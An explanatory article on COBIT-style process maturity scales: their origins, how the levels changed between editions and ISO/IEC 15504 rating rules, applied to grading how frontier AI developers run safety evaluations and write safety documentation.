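# Grading AI developers' safety practices on a COBIT-style maturity scale

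## What does it mean to grade a safety practice by its maturity?

A maturity scale is an ordered set of levels that describes how far an organisation has established, controlled and improved its way of working. One of the best known is part of COBIT, a framework for governing and managing information technology (IT) from the professional association ISACA, and runs from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (optimised). Managers and auditors use it to grade routine work such as planning IT spending or keeping systems secure. In principle, the same scale could grade how frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangers and document what they find.

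Two such developers, A and B, each test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon before releasing it. At company A, one researcher decided the test was needed, put it together over a few weeks and sent the results to a manager. At company B, a written procedure requires the test. A named person is responsible for the procedure, staff follow it at every release, and a colleague who did not run the test checks the quality of the work. The two tests might return the same score, and A's researcher might be the better scientist. But B is more likely to test properly at the next release, even if staff have changed jobs or the launch date has been brought forward by two weeks. A maturity grade is a number meant to reflect that difference in reliability.

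### The vocabulary

The international standard for process assessment vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2015) defines a process as a set of related activities that turns inputs into outputs. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities fits this definition. Its inputs are the model, a list of feared harms and staff time, and its output is a finding for whoever decides on the release. A practice is one type of activity inside a process, such as having biologists write the test questions.

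A process attribute is one aspect of a process that an assessor rates separately. Attributes are generic, so the same ones apply to backing up a database and to testing an AI model. *ISO/IEC 15504 measurement applied to COBIT process maturity* (Walker, McBride and colleagues, 2011) lists the six attributes in COBIT 4.1, the 2007 edition of the framework: responsibility and accountability; awareness and communication; policies, plans and procedures; tools and automation; skills and expertise; and goal setting and measurement. At level 1 for responsibility, people take ownership of problems on their own initiative, which describes company A almost exactly. At level 3, the organisation has defined who is responsible and named a process owner, as company B has.

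A process's profile is its set of attribute ratings. Company B might rate well on procedures and responsibility but badly on measurement, because nobody there has checked how often the tests miss something. Frameworks use different rules to reduce a profile to a single numerical level, and two companies can get the same level despite having quite different weaknesses.

The words "capability" and "maturity" cause some confusion. As Walker and colleagues point out, the ISO/IEC 15504 standard uses "capability" to describe one process and "maturity" to describe an organisation across a collection of processes. COBIT 4.1, however, uses "maturity" for a single process. In the AI field, "capability" nearly always means what a model can do.

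### The levels

Guldentops (2002), in *Governing Information Technology Through COBIT*, gives short descriptions of the levels in the framework's third edition, which amount to this:

- 0, Non-existent: the organisation applies no management process at all.
- 1, Initial: people do the work ad hoc and without organisation.
- 2, Repeatable: the work follows a regular pattern.
- 3, Defined: the organisation has documented the process and communicated it to staff.
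- 4, Managed: the organisation monitors and measures the process.
- 5, Optimised: the organisation follows best practice and automates the work.

In the longer descriptions, different people doing the same task at level 2 already follow similar procedures, but nobody has trained them to, and the work depends so heavily on what individuals know that errors are likely. Level 3 is weaker than its name suggests. The procedures are written down and staff have been trained in them, but following them is up to the individual, and Guldentops considers it unlikely that anyone would detect a deviation. Only at level 4 can the organisation monitor whether people comply and act when a process seems not to be working. Company B's checks therefore add to its maturity beyond what its written procedure contributes, provided that they catch departures from the procedure as well as mistakes in the results.

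People often call this a five-level scale although it has six numbers, mostly because COBIT built on a five-level model from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *Process Maturity*, a short summary, lists that model's levels from 1 (initial) to 5 (optimising). COBIT added a 0 for organisations with nothing to grade. Other bodies count six levels, including the German car industry association's quality management centre (VDA QMC) in its *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), a scheme for grading suppliers of vehicle electronics and software.

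Level 0 means different things on different scales. In COBIT, it describes an organisation that has not even recognised that there is an issue. In VDA QMC's scheme, a process that exists but fails to achieve its purpose is also at level 0. An AI developer that ran a fully documented but useless test at every release would score 0 there, but might score much higher under COBIT's older descriptions. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) observes that level 0 in maturity models generally means either non-existent or ad hoc work, and ad hoc work is level 1 in COBIT. A reader therefore cannot learn much from a "level 1" rating without knowing which scale it comes from.

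### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

ISO/IEC define a maturity level as a point on an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. Level 4 is above level 2, but it is not twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large, costly or useful as the step from 4 to 5.

This rules out averaging the levels, because their numbers are only labels in a fixed order. Suppose one developer is at level 4 for evaluation and level 1 for documentation, and another is at level 2 for both. Their averages are 2.5 and 2, which puts the first developer ahead. If the scale's designers had numbered the same six levels 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the order of the levels would be the same, but the averages would be 4 and 5, which puts the second developer ahead. The result depends on how the levels are numbered, even when the developers' practices are the same. Decimals raise a similar problem. Guldentops warns that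 a maturity scale that is too fine would be hard to use and would suggest a precision that nobody can justify.

### Three things a grade might describe

A grade attached to "AI safety testing" could describe how the developer runs the testing, how good the resulting findings are, or whether the tested model is safe. Each of these can be good or bad regardless of the others. A disciplined process can produce an accurate finding that a model is dangerous. A careless company can release a harmless model because the model is too weak to do much damage. Testers can also follow their procedure exactly and still measure the wrong thing.

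COBIT's levels mainly describe how an organisation runs a process. The IIA says such levels describe inputs or processes "believed to lead to better execution", but this belief is a hypothesis that someone has to check in each field. Walker and colleagues found that COBIT 4.1's attribute descriptions make no specific reference to whether the process meets its own control objectives, which they call a serious weakness. They therefore added a seventh attribute, process performance, to assess whether the process achieves its defined outcomes.

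COBIT does have tools for measuring results, but they are separate from its maturity levels. The IT Governance Institute's *IT Governance Using COBIT and Val IT* (2007) distinguishes performance indicators, which suggest whether a goal is likely to be met, from outcome measures, which show afterwards whether it was. In its computer security example, a company can count how often staff review the types of security event they monitor, how many incidents of unauthorised access occurred, how many incidents affected the business, and how many caused public embarrassment. Each count measures the outcome of one goal and serves as a performance indicator for the goal above it.

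A comparable chain for an AI developer might start with how often staff revise their assessment of likely threats, then move to how often a released model turned out to have a dangerous ability that the tests had missed, and end with the harm that people did with the model. A COBIT-style level most directly measures the start of that chain. That part is the easiest to observe before anything goes wrong, which is an advantage when the harm could be catastrophic, but it is also the furthest from what the public cares about.

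### What there is to grade: evaluation

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Industry guidance is most developed for testing capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a sequence of steps that starts well before any test.

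Staff begin with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause severe harm and how. They work with outside specialists to turn it into concrete threat scenarios. In a biological scenario, for instance, specialists may judge that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops most novices.

The developer bases the test on the scenario, and the effort required varies greatly. The easiest option is to compare the new model's scores on standard biology questions with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more direct option is to test whether the model can supply the missing skill. The most demanding option is to simulate a long stretch of the scenario. Novices attempt a safe stand-in for the core steps, some with access to the model and some without, and the developer measures how much access raises their success rate.

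Any of these tests can mislead if the model performs below its ability. Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, better instructions or additional training. Refusals are a common source of error, because a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to distinguish refusals from limits of capability.

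Finally, there has to be a decision threshold, a level of capability that the developer sets in advance and that triggers some action. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes many of these thresholds. One of Anthropic's, labelled CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI had two grades of threshold: a model that reached "High" needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development as well. Unlike maturity levels, which rank how well a company runs its work, these labels rank how dangerous a model could be.

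The Frontier Model Forum's guidance also recommends practices that a maturity assessor would recognise, such as separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, giving assessments enough resources, and making clear who is accountable for decisions based on the results. It separately addresses validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, which is much harder to judge from an organisation's structure.

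### What there is to grade: documentation

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. By METR's count, twelve companies had published one by December 2025. All twelve frameworks covered accountability and how the company would update the policy, nine set capability thresholds, and only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

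A system card accompanies a particular model and describes the evaluations the developer ran, the safeguards it put in place and the limits it knows of. A risk report is broader. In it, the developer uses evaluations, safeguards and other evidence to argue how much risk it thinks its models pose and why it considers that risk acceptable.

Documentation is a process in its own right. A company can draft its system cards the night before a launch, or it can work from a standard template with an owner, a reviewer and a rule for corrections. But outsiders mostly see the evaluations through these documents, so a developer that tests carelessly and writes well may look more mature than one that tests carefully and publishes little. Grading documentation and evaluations separately helps only if whoever grades the evaluations has some evidence besides the system card.

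### What people use a grade for

The oldest use of a maturity scale is diagnosis. Guldentops describes managers placing their own organisation on the scale, choosing the level they want to reach and planning the work in between. The target can be below 5. In IT, it depends on how heavily the business relies on technology and how valuable its information is. By the same reasoning, a company whose models are far behind the frontier might sensibly aim lower than a company at the frontier. Self-assessment is normal for this use, and an inflated score mostly misleads the company's own managers. ISO/IEC (2019) list self-assessment among the purposes of their measurement framework.

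To compare developers by maturity level, different assessors must reach the same level from the same facts. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026) tested a maturity model for replacing encryption methods and found that its criteria left too much to judgement. One criterion asks for an "in-depth understanding" of the systems under review, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether it had been met. If a ranking of AI developers relied on wording like this, a developer's position would depend partly on who assessed it.

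The third use of a maturity scale is to set a required minimum. Saudi Arabia's central bank, SAMA, has a 0-to-5 scale for the IT controls of the institutions it oversees, and the Central Bank of Nigeria's *Target Maturity Levels* defines a similar set. An ordinal scale suits this purpose well, since a regulator needs to know only whether an institution meets the minimum. But once a licence or a contract depends on reaching level 3, the gap between a high 2 and a low 3 matters more than any other on the scale, and companies have a strong incentive to focus on satisfying the assessor. Guldentops, one of COBIT's early designers, advises avoiding, where possible, discrete levels that create thresholds that are hard to cross.

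## Where did COBIT's scale come from, and how cumulative is it?

COBIT's scale derives from two earlier scales. One describes stages that a company passes through and leaves behind, while the other sets requirements that a company must keep meeting as it takes on harder ones. Only a scale made of requirements can be cumulative, meaning that an organisation at level 3 must also satisfy levels 1 and 2. COBIT's publishers have moved between the two approaches, so whether the scale is cumulative depends on the edition.

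### From factory quality to defence software

Philip Crosby, an American quality manager, published the quality management maturity grid in his 1979 book *Quality Is Free*. Its five stages are uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty, and each has a description of how a company's managers think about quality and handle problems. The descriptions range from managers not knowing why the company has quality problems to knowing why it has none. A manager using the grid picks the description that fits best. The stages are not cumulative, because managers leave one stage behind when they reach the next.

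Watts Humphrey developed a related scheme for software, first at IBM and from 1986 at the Software Engineering Institute. The US Air Force paid for the work because it wanted to judge how contractors worked before it gave them contracts. Software subcontractors on military projects had gone over budget and delivered far later than planned, if at all. Humphrey published the framework in 1988, and by 1993 the institute had expanded it into version 1.1 of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM).

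The CMM also has five levels, but every level above the first has a list of "key process areas", which are groups of activities with goals that an assessor can check. Level 2 includes planning projects and tracking versions. Level 3 adds staff training and peer review, level 4 adds statistical control of the work, and level 5 adds the prevention of defects. An organisation stays at level 1 until it meets the goals of level 2. To reach level 3, it must meet the goals of both levels 2 and 3, and it cannot skip a level.

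Rout (2004) summarised the reasoning behind this fixed order in a talk that questioned it. An organisation first gets basic management in place, then makes its performance consistent throughout, then applies statistical control, then keeps improving. Part of this order is hard to avoid. If every project team counts errors in its own way, a company-wide error rate means very little, and nobody can tell whether a change has lowered it. The Software Engineering Institute also believed that software work became more predictable as an organisation moved up the levels, although it acknowledged that the evidence was not rigorous.

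### How the scale entered COBIT

Maturity levels first appeared in COBIT's third edition, published in 2000, as part of a new set of guidelines for managers. The Dutch journal Compact traces the framework to the financial audit community of the mid-1990s. Auditors saw that the organisations they examined were automating more of their work and needed a framework for auditing IT. ISACA released COBIT in 1996 as a set of control objectives, which are statements of what an organisation should achieve by controlling a particular IT activity. A broader second edition followed in 1998.

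COBIT's third edition covered 34 processes and had 318 detailed control objectives. Under one objective, given as an example in the IT Governance Institute's *COBIT Student Book* (2004), management should identify all services provided by outside suppliers and document the technical and organisational interfaces with them. An auditor can check whether a company has done this. Managers also wanted to know, for example, how far to go in controlling IT, whether the benefit justified the cost, and what other companies did. The maturity scale let them compare their own organisation with the best in their industry and with international standards.

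COBIT's designers took the scale from the CMM but applied it differently. A CMM level covers a whole organisation, while COBIT grades each of its 34 processes separately. The CMM's levels are cumulative because they contain different activities, so an organisation can both plan its projects and hold peer reviews. A single process, such as managing suppliers, cannot be both informal and standardised in the same respect. COBIT's level 3 therefore describes a later condition of the same activity. In this respect the scale is closer to Crosby's grid than to the CMM.

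### The threshold principle

Under the threshold principle, an organisation must meet the lower levels before it can reach a higher one. Guldentops warned in 2002 against thresholds that are hard to cross, and in 2003 advised assessors to follow the principle where possible without being "too stringent about it". The two pieces of advice are consistent if the threshold is a default that allows exceptions. A company that has documented how it manages suppliers would then get level 3 despite a small gap at a lower level, but not despite a serious one. The assessor has to decide how large a gap to accept, and assessors will differ on this.

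In COBIT 4.1 (2007), the IT Governance Institute kept the six levels but wrote that they "are not designed for use as a threshold model". It described them as profiles that a company should recognise as current or possible future states of a process. Unlike the original CMM, COBIT was not intended to measure levels precisely or to certify that a company had met one exactly. The institute expected a typical assessment to find a process meeting conditions at several levels at once.

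The institute gives the example of a process that is largely at level 3 but still falls short of some lower-level requirements. The company is already working on measuring the process's performance, which belongs to level 4. The institute thought it would be wrong to call a process undefined when parts of it are well defined but the full definition is incomplete.

An assessor who treats the levels as strictly cumulative would have to keep this process below level 3 until the company had closed the gaps at the lower levels. Researchers in the Helmholtz Association, a network of German research centres, read COBIT's levels this way in a paper on the quality of research data. Their reading contradicts the text of COBIT 4.1, though it fits the next edition quite well.

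COBIT 4.1 also distinguishes capability, which the levels measure, from coverage and control. Coverage is how widely a company applies a process, and control concerns what the company does about its risks. A company might manage security to a high standard on its most critical systems and much more loosely elsewhere, which could be a sensible use of money. But a reader can't tell from a level alone which systems it applies to.

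### The same number in different editions

COBIT 5, released in 2012, replaced the old scale with the capability levels of ISO/IEC 15504. TechTarget's *How CMMI models compare and map to the COBIT framework* lists these, from 0 to 5, as incomplete, performed, managed, established, predictable and optimizing. The range of numbers stayed the same, but the method for assigning them changed a good deal.

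ISO/IEC 15504 separates what a process is for from how well an organisation manages it. *IT governance COBIT 5 version s1e9* (2013) sets out the standard's rules, under which a process description covers only the purpose and outcomes of the process. The description cannot include whether anyone measures the process or has formally documented it, because the levels above 1 cover that. Level 1 therefore has a single attribute, whether the process achieves its purpose, and each higher level adds two more. At level 2, the organisation manages both the performance of the process and its outputs. At level 3, it defines a standard process and puts it into use. To reach a level, an organisation must at least largely achieve that level's attributes and fully achieve all those below, so COBIT 5's rules make its scale cumulative.

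COBIT 2019 changed the scale again. ISACA describes the new edition's approach to assessment as aligned with the levels of Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) version 2.0 and extending them. CMMI is the successor to the CMM, and ISACA had bought the organisation behind it in March 2016, ITWeb reported. The change brought COBIT's scale back to the family of models it came from, but did not restore the levels' old meanings.

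| Level | Third edition and COBIT 4.1 | COBIT 5 | COBIT 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No recognisable process | The process is missing or does not achieve its purpose | Basic capability is lacking |
| 1 | Ad hoc work, case by case | The process achieves its purpose | The process more or less achieves its purpose, with an incomplete set of activities |
| 2 | Similar procedures, without formal training | The organisation also plans, monitors and adjusts the work | The process achieves its purpose, with a basic but complete set of activities |
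| 3 | Documented procedures that staff may or may not follow | The organisation also uses a defined standard process | The process is also well defined and more organised |
| 4 | The organisation monitors compliance and acts on problems | The process also runs within defined limits | The organisation also measures performance |
| 5 | Best practice and integrated automation | The organisation also keeps improving the process | The organisation also keeps improving the process |

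The same word can also refer to different levels. "Managed" is level 4 in COBIT 4.1 and level 2 in COBIT 5. "Performed" is level 1 in COBIT 5, but ISACA's *Defining Target Capability Levels in COBIT 2019* uses it to describe level 2 in COBIT 2019. The article gives the example of a manufacturing company that sets targets of 3 or 4 for its most important processes. A target of 3 carried over from COBIT 4.1 would mean something different, because the older level 3 doesn't depend on whether staff follow the procedures or whether the process works.

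Individual practices also changed levels. COBIT 4.1 places defined responsibilities and a named process owner at level 3, whereas ISO/IEC 15504 expects an organisation to assign responsibilities at level 2. COBIT 4.1 places monitoring whether staff comply with procedures at level 4, whereas ISO/IEC 15504 expects an organisation to monitor its work against a plan at level 2.

The bottom of the scale changed most. SecurityLab's *Про зрелость процессов, COBIT и CISA/CISM* says that a process at level 1 on the older scale may drop to 0 on the newer one if it does not achieve its outcomes. ISACA's *Process Capability Assessment Using COBIT 5 as a Compliance Requirement* says that a lack of evidence that the process works can have the same effect.

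Company A, the AI developer where a single researcher built a test for biological weapons risk, could get three different grades for the same work. Under COBIT 4.1 it is at level 1 because its approach is ad hoc. Under COBIT 5 it is at level 1 if the test achieves its purpose and level 0 if it does not. Under COBIT 2019 it might reach level 2 if the researcher's work amounts to a basic but complete set of activities. A company that assessed itself before and after switching editions could therefore record a decline or an improvement without having changed its practices.

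### COBIT 2019's wording and its arithmetic

The wording of COBIT 2019's level definitions is mostly cumulative. A process at level 4 achieves its purpose, is well defined and has its performance measured, and level 5 keeps all of this and adds continuous improvement. But ISACA provided a process assessment model for COBIT 5 and not for COBIT 2019, and the definitions alone do not specify how to calculate a level.

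COBIT 2019 assigns a capability level to each of its activities. ISACA's *Building a Maturity Model for COBIT 2019 Based on CMMI* counts 1,202 of them. The assessor has to combine the results for each practice's activities into a level for that practice. For organisations in the early stages of maturity, the article suggests a simple average. This is easy to calculate but not cumulative, because good work on harder activities can make up for a basic activity that nobody does. A threshold would prevent this.

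A level based on a list of activities is also only as good as the list. ITWeb objected that COBIT 2019 does not properly define the activities for managing availability, which means keeping systems running when people need them. A company grading this process has no recognised standard within the framework to measure itself against and would need to add its own activities. Two companies that did so would probably add different ones, making their levels hard to compare.

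COBIT 2019 is stricter about groups of processes. It uses "capability" for a single process and "maturity" for a focus area, which is a topic such as cybersecurity that draws on several processes. A focus area reaches a maturity level only when every process in it has reached the corresponding capability level, so the area's maturity level is that of its lowest-rated process. This is similar to how the CMM grades whole organisations.

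### Descriptions and requirements

Adding a strict cumulative rule to COBIT 4.1's levels would not work, because many of the descriptions contradict one another. For example, an organisation that has standardised and documented its procedures, as level 3 describes, cannot also fit the level 1 description, which is of an organisation with no standardised processes.

The contradictions continue almost to the top of the scale. At level 2, the organisation relies heavily on what individuals know. At level 3, formal training still depends on individual initiative, and at level 4 the organisation uses automation only in a limited or fragmented way. An organisation should lose these weaknesses as it matures. The level 2 description of responsibility in COBIT 4.1 even includes confusion about who is responsible when problems occur and a tendency towards a culture of blame, which an assessor could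 not sensibly require of an organisation at level 4.

Walker and colleagues matched COBIT 4.1's attribute descriptions to the ratings used in ISO/IEC 15504. The level 1 description corresponded to a rating of "not achieved" for all six attributes, and so did the level 2 description for tools and for goal setting. Under their conversion, a process could therefore qualify for level 1 without achieving anything on COBIT's own attributes. It only had to achieve something on process performance, the attribute they had added.

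The *Information Technology Governance Maturity Model* (2021), from the regulator SAMA, has the same problem. It requires institutions to meet all the criteria of the preceding levels before they reach level 3, 4 or 5, but its criteria for level 0 include having no documentation. Read literally, this rule would require a bank at level 3 both to have documentation and to have none. Assessors are unlikely to apply it that way, but they have to decide for themselves which lower-level criteria should carry over.

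A cumulative scale needs requirements that an organisation can meet at the same time, just as a university graduate still holds a school certificate. If R1 to R5 are the requirements for the five levels above 0, an organisation's level is the highest number k for which it meets every requirement from R1 to Rk. An organisation that fails R1 is at level 0, even if it meets R2 to R5. On a descriptive scale, the assessor instead chooses the description that fits best. If two descriptions fit a process equally well, that suggests the descriptions are vague or the process is uneven.

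Most of COBIT 4.1's levels are easy to rewrite as requirements. Level 2 would require people who do the same task to follow similar procedures. Level 3 would require the organisation to standardise and document those procedures and train staff in them. Level 4 would require it to monitor compliance and act when the process is not working. An organisation at level 5 can still meet all of these requirements.

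Level 1 is harder, because removing the defects from its old description leaves only an organisation that has recognised a problem and does something about it from time to time. That requirement is very weak, and a company could build on it up to level 4 with procedures that everyone follows but that accomplish little. ISO/IEC 15504 requires much more at level 1, where the process must achieve its purpose. This makes every higher level more meaningful, but an assessor then needs evidence that the process works before granting any level above 0, and for some processes that is the hardest evidence to get.

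## How is a level worked out from the evidence?

An assessor uses documents and interviews to assign a process a single level. COBIT 4.1 described the levels but left most of the steps for choosing one to the assessor. ISO/IEC 15504 specified those steps, and COBIT 5 adopted them, while others devised their own methods for scoring COBIT's older descriptions. Depending on the method, the same findings about one process can lead to a level as low as 0 or as high as 4.

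### Nine attributes and the evidence for them

The ISO/IEC 15504 method rates nine process attributes and lists the results an organisation obtains when it fully achieves each one. The standard that replaced the measurement part of 15504 gives these lists in wording close to the original (ISO/IEC, 2015). A "work product" is anything the process produces, such as a test report.

| Level | Attribute | What the assessor looks for |
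| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Process performance | The process achieves its defined outcomes |
| 2 | Performance management | The organisation sets objectives, plans and monitors the work, and assigns responsibilities and resources |
| 2 | Work product management | The organisation defines what its outputs must contain, controls them and reviews them |
| 3 | Process definition | A standard process exists, with rules for adapting it and a list of the roles and skills it needs |
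| 3 | Process deployment | Competent staff use the standard process, and the organisation collects data on how well it works |
| 4 | Quantitative analysis | The organisation sets numerical objectives for the process and measures progress towards them |
| 4 | Quantitative control | The organisation finds the causes of variation in the results and corrects them |
| 5 | Process innovation | The organisation looks for better ways to run the process, with stated aims |
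| 5 | Innovation implementation | The organisation assesses changes beforehand, manages them and checks whether they worked |

In the 2019 edition, ISO/IEC added a process assurance attribute at level 3 and merged the two attributes at level 5, which kept the total at nine. VDA QMC still uses the older set of attributes for car suppliers and applies it to every process it covers, including the testing of machine-learning models.

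Only the level 1 attribute depends on the purpose of the process. For product release, VDA QMC lists five outcomes, and an assessor looks for evidence of each: the supplier decides what the release will contain, assembles it from controlled components, writes the documentation, approves the release against defined criteria and makes it available to the customer.

The evidence consists of work products and of statements by the people who perform or manage the process. Walker and colleagues suggest that job descriptions or a project plan may show who is responsible for what, and that meeting minutes are often the fallback when no formal document exists. For resources, they recommend comparing the money, people and tools the company assigned with what staff had requested in the budget. If an AI developer's policy promised enough staff for safety tests, this comparison would show whether the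 testers got them.

VDA QMC warns against treating its lists of evidence as a mandatory checklist, because one document can cover several items and a small company will organise its records differently from a large one. Assessors therefore have to use a lot of judgement, but 15504 requires them to record how they reached each rating and which evidence supports it, so that someone else can check their reasoning.

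### From evidence to ratings

The assessor gives each attribute one of four ratings:

- N, not achieved (0–15%): there is little or no evidence of achievement.
- P, partially achieved (above 15% and up to 50%): there is some achievement, but parts of it may be unpredictable.
- L, largely achieved (above 50% and up to 85%): there is a systematic approach and significant achievement, with some weaknesses.
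- F, fully achieved (above 85%): there is a complete and systematic approach, with no significant weaknesses.

The percentages are less exact than they look. ISO/IEC define a rating as a judgement of how far the process achieves the attribute, and assessors have no way to measure the difference between 84% and 87%. In practice, the choice between L and F often depends on whether the assessor considers a weakness significant.

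The lead assessor also chooses how detailed the judgements will be, and has to name the chosen method in the assessment report. A company performs the same process many times, and the standard calls each occasion an instance. For example, the tests before one release would be one instance of a testing process. In the most detailed method, the assessor judges every listed result for every instance and then combines the judgements. In a less detailed method, the assessor rates each attribute as a whole for every instance. In the simplest, the assessor gives one rating for all instances together.

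El-Emam and Jung (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the ISO/IEC 15504 Assessment Model*, collected questionnaires from the lead assessors of 57 assessments that used a draft of the standard. In 98% of the assessments, the lead assessor thought the team had a moderate or extensive understanding of the four ratings. But in about 44%, the lead assessor had difficulty distinguishing L from P more often than not, compared with 25% for F and L and 21% for P and N.

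The assessors were also less confident near the top of the scale. For each attribute at levels 1 to 3, at least 93% were confident that they understood it well enough to judge it consistently. For the attributes at levels 4 and 5, this fell to between 70% and 74%, with wide margins of error because about a third of the assessments did not go that high. These answers suggest that a reader should trust a 4 or a 5 less than a 2. However, they measure how difficult the assessors found the judgements, and two assessors who both hesitate over a rating may still choose the same one.

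### From ratings to a level

Reaching a level requires at least an L for each of that level's own attributes and an F for every attribute of the levels below it. COBIT 5 took this cumulative rule from ISO/IEC 15504. El-Emam and Jung set out the same rule for the draft they studied, and VDA QMC still has it in its 2026 model.

Suppose an assessor rates a company's product release process F for process performance, F for performance management, L for work product management, and F for both attributes at level 3. The process is at level 2. An L for work product management is enough for level 2, but level 3 requires an F, however good the company's standard process is.

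A company can have some weaknesses at the highest level it has reached, but it has to fix them before it can move up. Even the lower levels don't have to be perfect, because "fully achieved" allows up to 15% to be missing.

Under this rule, N and P have the same effect because neither is enough for any level. The distinction between them, which assessors found easiest to make, therefore doesn't affect the level. Assessors found it hardest to distinguish L from P, and a process that has met all the lower requirements reaches the next level if it is rated L but not if it is rated P.

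A level rating also shows only that an organisation is capable of performing its processes at that level. ISO/IEC state that it does not guarantee that the organisation will do so.

### Converting the ratings to COBIT 4.1

Walker and colleagues wanted to give processes a COBIT 4.1 level that someone could trace back to evidence. They matched each of COBIT's six attributes with the results in 15504 that deal with the same subject. For skills and expertise, for example, the assessor rates whether the standard process identifies the competences people need and whether the people doing the work have them. The assessor combines the results for each attribute into one rating. Walker and colleagues added a seventh rating, for process performance. The assessor then compares all seven with a table of minimum ratings.

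| COBIT attribute | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process performance (added) | P | L | F | F | F |
| Responsibility and accountability | N | P | L | F | F |
| Awareness and communication | N | P | L | F | F |
| Policies, plans and procedures | N | P | L | F | F |
| Tools and automation | N | N | P | L | F |
| Skills and expertise | N | P | L | F | F |
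| Goal setting and measurement | N | N | P | L | F |

The process gets the highest level for which it meets all seven minimums. No minimum is lower at a higher level, so a process that qualifies for level 4 also qualifies for levels 1 to 3. The conversion therefore turns COBIT 4.1's descriptions into a cumulative scale, even though they contradict one another.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with a process whose seven ratings, in the order of the table, are F, F, F, L, L, L and F. It meets every minimum for level 3 but misses level 4 because policies and skills are rated L and both need an F. In the sample, the policies rating depends on a single result, whether the company has defined a standard process. Staff competence lowers the skills rating.

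The rating for tools is also L, but that is enough for level 4. It combines three Fs with two Ps, one for identifying the infrastructure that the standard process needs and one for providing its resources. The company could reach level 4 by fixing its policies and skills, without addressing either of these weaknesses in its tools.

A level 5 from this conversion is also easier to get than a level 5 under 15504. Walker and colleagues used no results from the standard's level 4 and 5 attributes, partly because COBIT's descriptions of measurement are mainly about whether a process is effective. They also left out work product management, so a process could in principle get seven Fs, and therefore COBIT level 5, while nobody controlled or reviewed its outputs. Under the 15504 rule, the same process would be at level 1.

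Walker and colleagues report in the 2012 version that they tried the method on 13 IT service processes at two customer sites. Users strongly liked the objectivity of the result, particularly where a contract required a certain level. This is good evidence that people want a traceable grade, but it doesn't show that the grades were correct.

### Scoring agreement with the descriptions

Pederiva (2003), in *The COBIT Maturity Model in a Vendor Evaluation Case*, took a simpler approach based directly on COBIT's descriptions. The assessor splits each level's description into separate statements and scores how true each one is of the process, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average score for a level shows how well its description fits the process.

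The assessor then normalises these averages by dividing each by their total, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. Next, the assessor multiplies each share by its level number and adds the results. If the averages are 0.5 for level 2, 1 for level 3, 0.5 for level 4 and 0 for the other levels, the shares are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for levels 2, 3 and 4. The process's score is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.

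This method fits how COBIT 4.1 treats its levels, since a typical process matches parts of several descriptions. It also takes little effort. Walker and colleagues consider it adequate for the least rigorous of the three types of assessment in 15504. But the method is not cumulative, and Pederiva said a strictly incremental method was still needed.

Guldentops pointed out three difficulties with scoring descriptions of this kind, and all of them appear in the wording of COBIT 4.1.

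Some qualifiers grow stronger from level to level. At level 2 the company has identified the skills it needs in critical areas, and at level 3 in all areas. If a company has done this in all areas, one assessor might agree with the level 2 statement because the critical areas are included, while another might reject it because it understates what the company does.

Other statements are negative, such as "no measurement takes place" at level 1. Agreement with this statement should lower the score towards 1, and in Pederiva's method it does. But an assessor who reads the same score as the percentage of requirements met would give the company credit for its lack of measurement.

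Finally, some attributes are left out of the higher levels because a company at those levels should already have dealt with them. COBIT 4.1 mentions at level 4 that management has approved and signed off the policies, and does not repeat this at level 5. An assessor who scored only the level 5 statements would never check for this approval. A cumulative rule solves this problem because it requires the assessor to check the lower levels too. It does not help with the qualifiers or the negative statements, which someone has to rewrite as requirements first.

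### One process, four grades

Suppose someone has done this rewriting, and a process scores 95% on the requirements for level 1, 80% for level 2, 60% for level 3, 90% for level 4 and 10% for level 5. For simplicity, each level has one figure instead of one for each attribute. The process nearly always does its job, and the company mostly plans it well. The standard procedure has large gaps, the measurement is excellent, and the company does almost nothing to improve the process.

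| Rule | Calculation | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 15504 | Level 1 is F (95%) and level 2 is L (80%), which is enough for level 2. Level 3 would need an F at level 2. | 2 |
| Every level so far largely met | 95%, 80%, 60% and 90% are all above 50%, but 10% is not. | 4 |
| Every requirement met in full | Level 1 is at 95%, which is below 100%. | 0 |
| Weighted average | (1 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.10) = 8.45 ÷ 3.35 | about 2.5 |

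The 2 from the ISO/IEC rule does not reflect the excellent measurement or how close the process is to level 3. The 60% at level 3 is the lowest of the first four figures, but it already counts as largely achieved. The process misses level 3 because of the 80% at level 2, and raising that figure to 86% would be enough to reach level 3.

The rating of 4 hides the gaps in the procedure. If staff carefully monitor compliance with a procedure that covers little more than half of the work, they will have good figures for only that part. A cumulative scale should expose this kind of weakness, but a 50% threshold at every level is too low to do so.

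The 0 reveals almost nothing about this process, since a process that does not exist would get the same score. The Saudi central bank is almost as strict, requiring institutions to meet all the criteria of the preceding levels. Requiring everything does have one advantage, which is that a company cannot make up for an essential test it never ran by doing well on less important ones. With a percentage, all requirements are interchangeable, so the missing 5% might be trivial or might be the most important item on the list.

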